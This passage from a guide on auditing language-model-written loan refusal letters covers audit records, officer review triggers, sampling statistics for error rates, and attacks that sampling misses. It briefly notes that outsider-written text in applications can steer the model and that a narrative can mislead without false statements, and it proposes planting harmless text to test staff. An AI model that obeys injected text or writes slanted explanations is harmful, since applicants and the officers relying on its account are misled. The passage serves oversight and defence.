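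A bank can adopt the hashes and signed records without the special hardware. The hardware is worthwhile mainly if the auditor doesn't trust the bank or its cloud provider. If the bank rents its language model from another company, it can record the model's version name but may be unable to verify it.

The record also needs protection from outsiders, because it holds the applicant's data and SHAP values.

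### Who sees the raw output

The loan officer should see the score, the threshold and the attribution table on the same screen as the narrative. Her supervisor also needs the original applications and monthly counts of inputs, scores and overruled decisions. Those counts would have exposed the zero balances.

Auditors and regulators need access to the whole record through their own read-only database account. If they had to get it through the language interface, any fault that misled the officers could mislead them too. The people who write the prompts should not be able to edit or delete records.

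The applicant gets the facts the bank used, the main reasons for the decision and what would have changed it. If she disputes the letter, someone who did not make the decision should compare the letter with the record. The bank gives any SHAP values it considers a trade secret to the regulator or court.

Nobody has time to study every table, so the bank should define when a person must look past the prose. An officer should open the table, and the original application where relevant, if:

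- the score is within 0.10 of the threshold, since a small change in the inputs could reverse the decision
- the main inputs favour the applicant but the decision doesn't
- an input's direction changes when the software recomputes the attributions
- the language model has read text written by an outsider
- the narrative has persuaded her to change her first decision
- the applicant disputes a fact or a reason

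An analyst should likewise check the query and underlying data before the bank uses a figure to change its lending rules or sends it to a regulator. Software can enforce the officer's check by hiding the narrative until she has opened the table. The bank then has to give her enough time for the check, and it should publish how long reviews take. The US military has not published this for Maven.

### How many narratives to check

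The bank also needs to know how many of its letters are wrong. Staff can take a random sample and compare each letter with its audit record. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. If 1% of all letters were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be:

> 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

That is just under 5%, so the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of letters checked gives approximately the same limit.

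| Letters checked | Errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Work at 5 minutes a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 250 hours |

A sample of 300 with no errors is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.0%, so a bank that sends 10,000 refusals a month could still be sending up to 100 wrong ones. This limit assumes that staff spot every error. If they catch only 80%, it rises to about 1.2%.

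The error rate can be much higher in a smaller group than it is overall. Because language models can misstate the reasons more often for some groups, Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend auditing narratives for fairness separately from the predictive model. If 60 of the 300 letters went to applicants under 30, finding no errors among them shows only that the rate for that group is below 4.9%. To support a limit of 1% for each group, staff have to check 300 letters from each. They should also start a new sample whenever the bank changes the predictive model, the language model or the prompt, because older letters provide little evidence about the new system.

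### Attacks that random samples miss

Random sampling measures how often errors occur across all letters, but an attacker needs to change only a few. Suppose a dishonest employee alters five of the month's 10,000 letters. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is:

> 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14, or 14%

Staff would have to check about 4,500 letters to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. If the employee altered five letters every month, the monthly samples would have an 84% chance of including at least one of them within a year, but by then he would have altered 60.

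A reader may also find nothing wrong with an altered letter. If someone rewrites letters after the software has stored its copies, the stored copies will all be correct. An explanation can persuade without making any false statements, for example by describing the evidence for the model's advice at length and the evidence against it only briefly.

The automated faithfulness check should therefore cover every letter, and software should compare the hashes of the displayed and approved text. Staff can then concentrate on the cases an attacker is most likely to target, such as applications with unusual free text, approvals that went against the model's advice, and clusters of cases from one broker or employee. The bank can test these checks by planting harmless text in a few dummy applications and counting how many of them staff catch.

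Persuasive wording needs a different test. A change to the prompt affects every letter, so a second person should approve it. The bank can also hide the narrative in a random 5% of cases and show the officer only the table. If officers overrule the model in 10% of those cases but 4% of the others, the narratives are changing their decisions. Officers who read the text may be dropping unfounded doubts, or they may be dropping valid ones. To find out which, the bank can repeat the comparison on past loans whose outcomes it knows.
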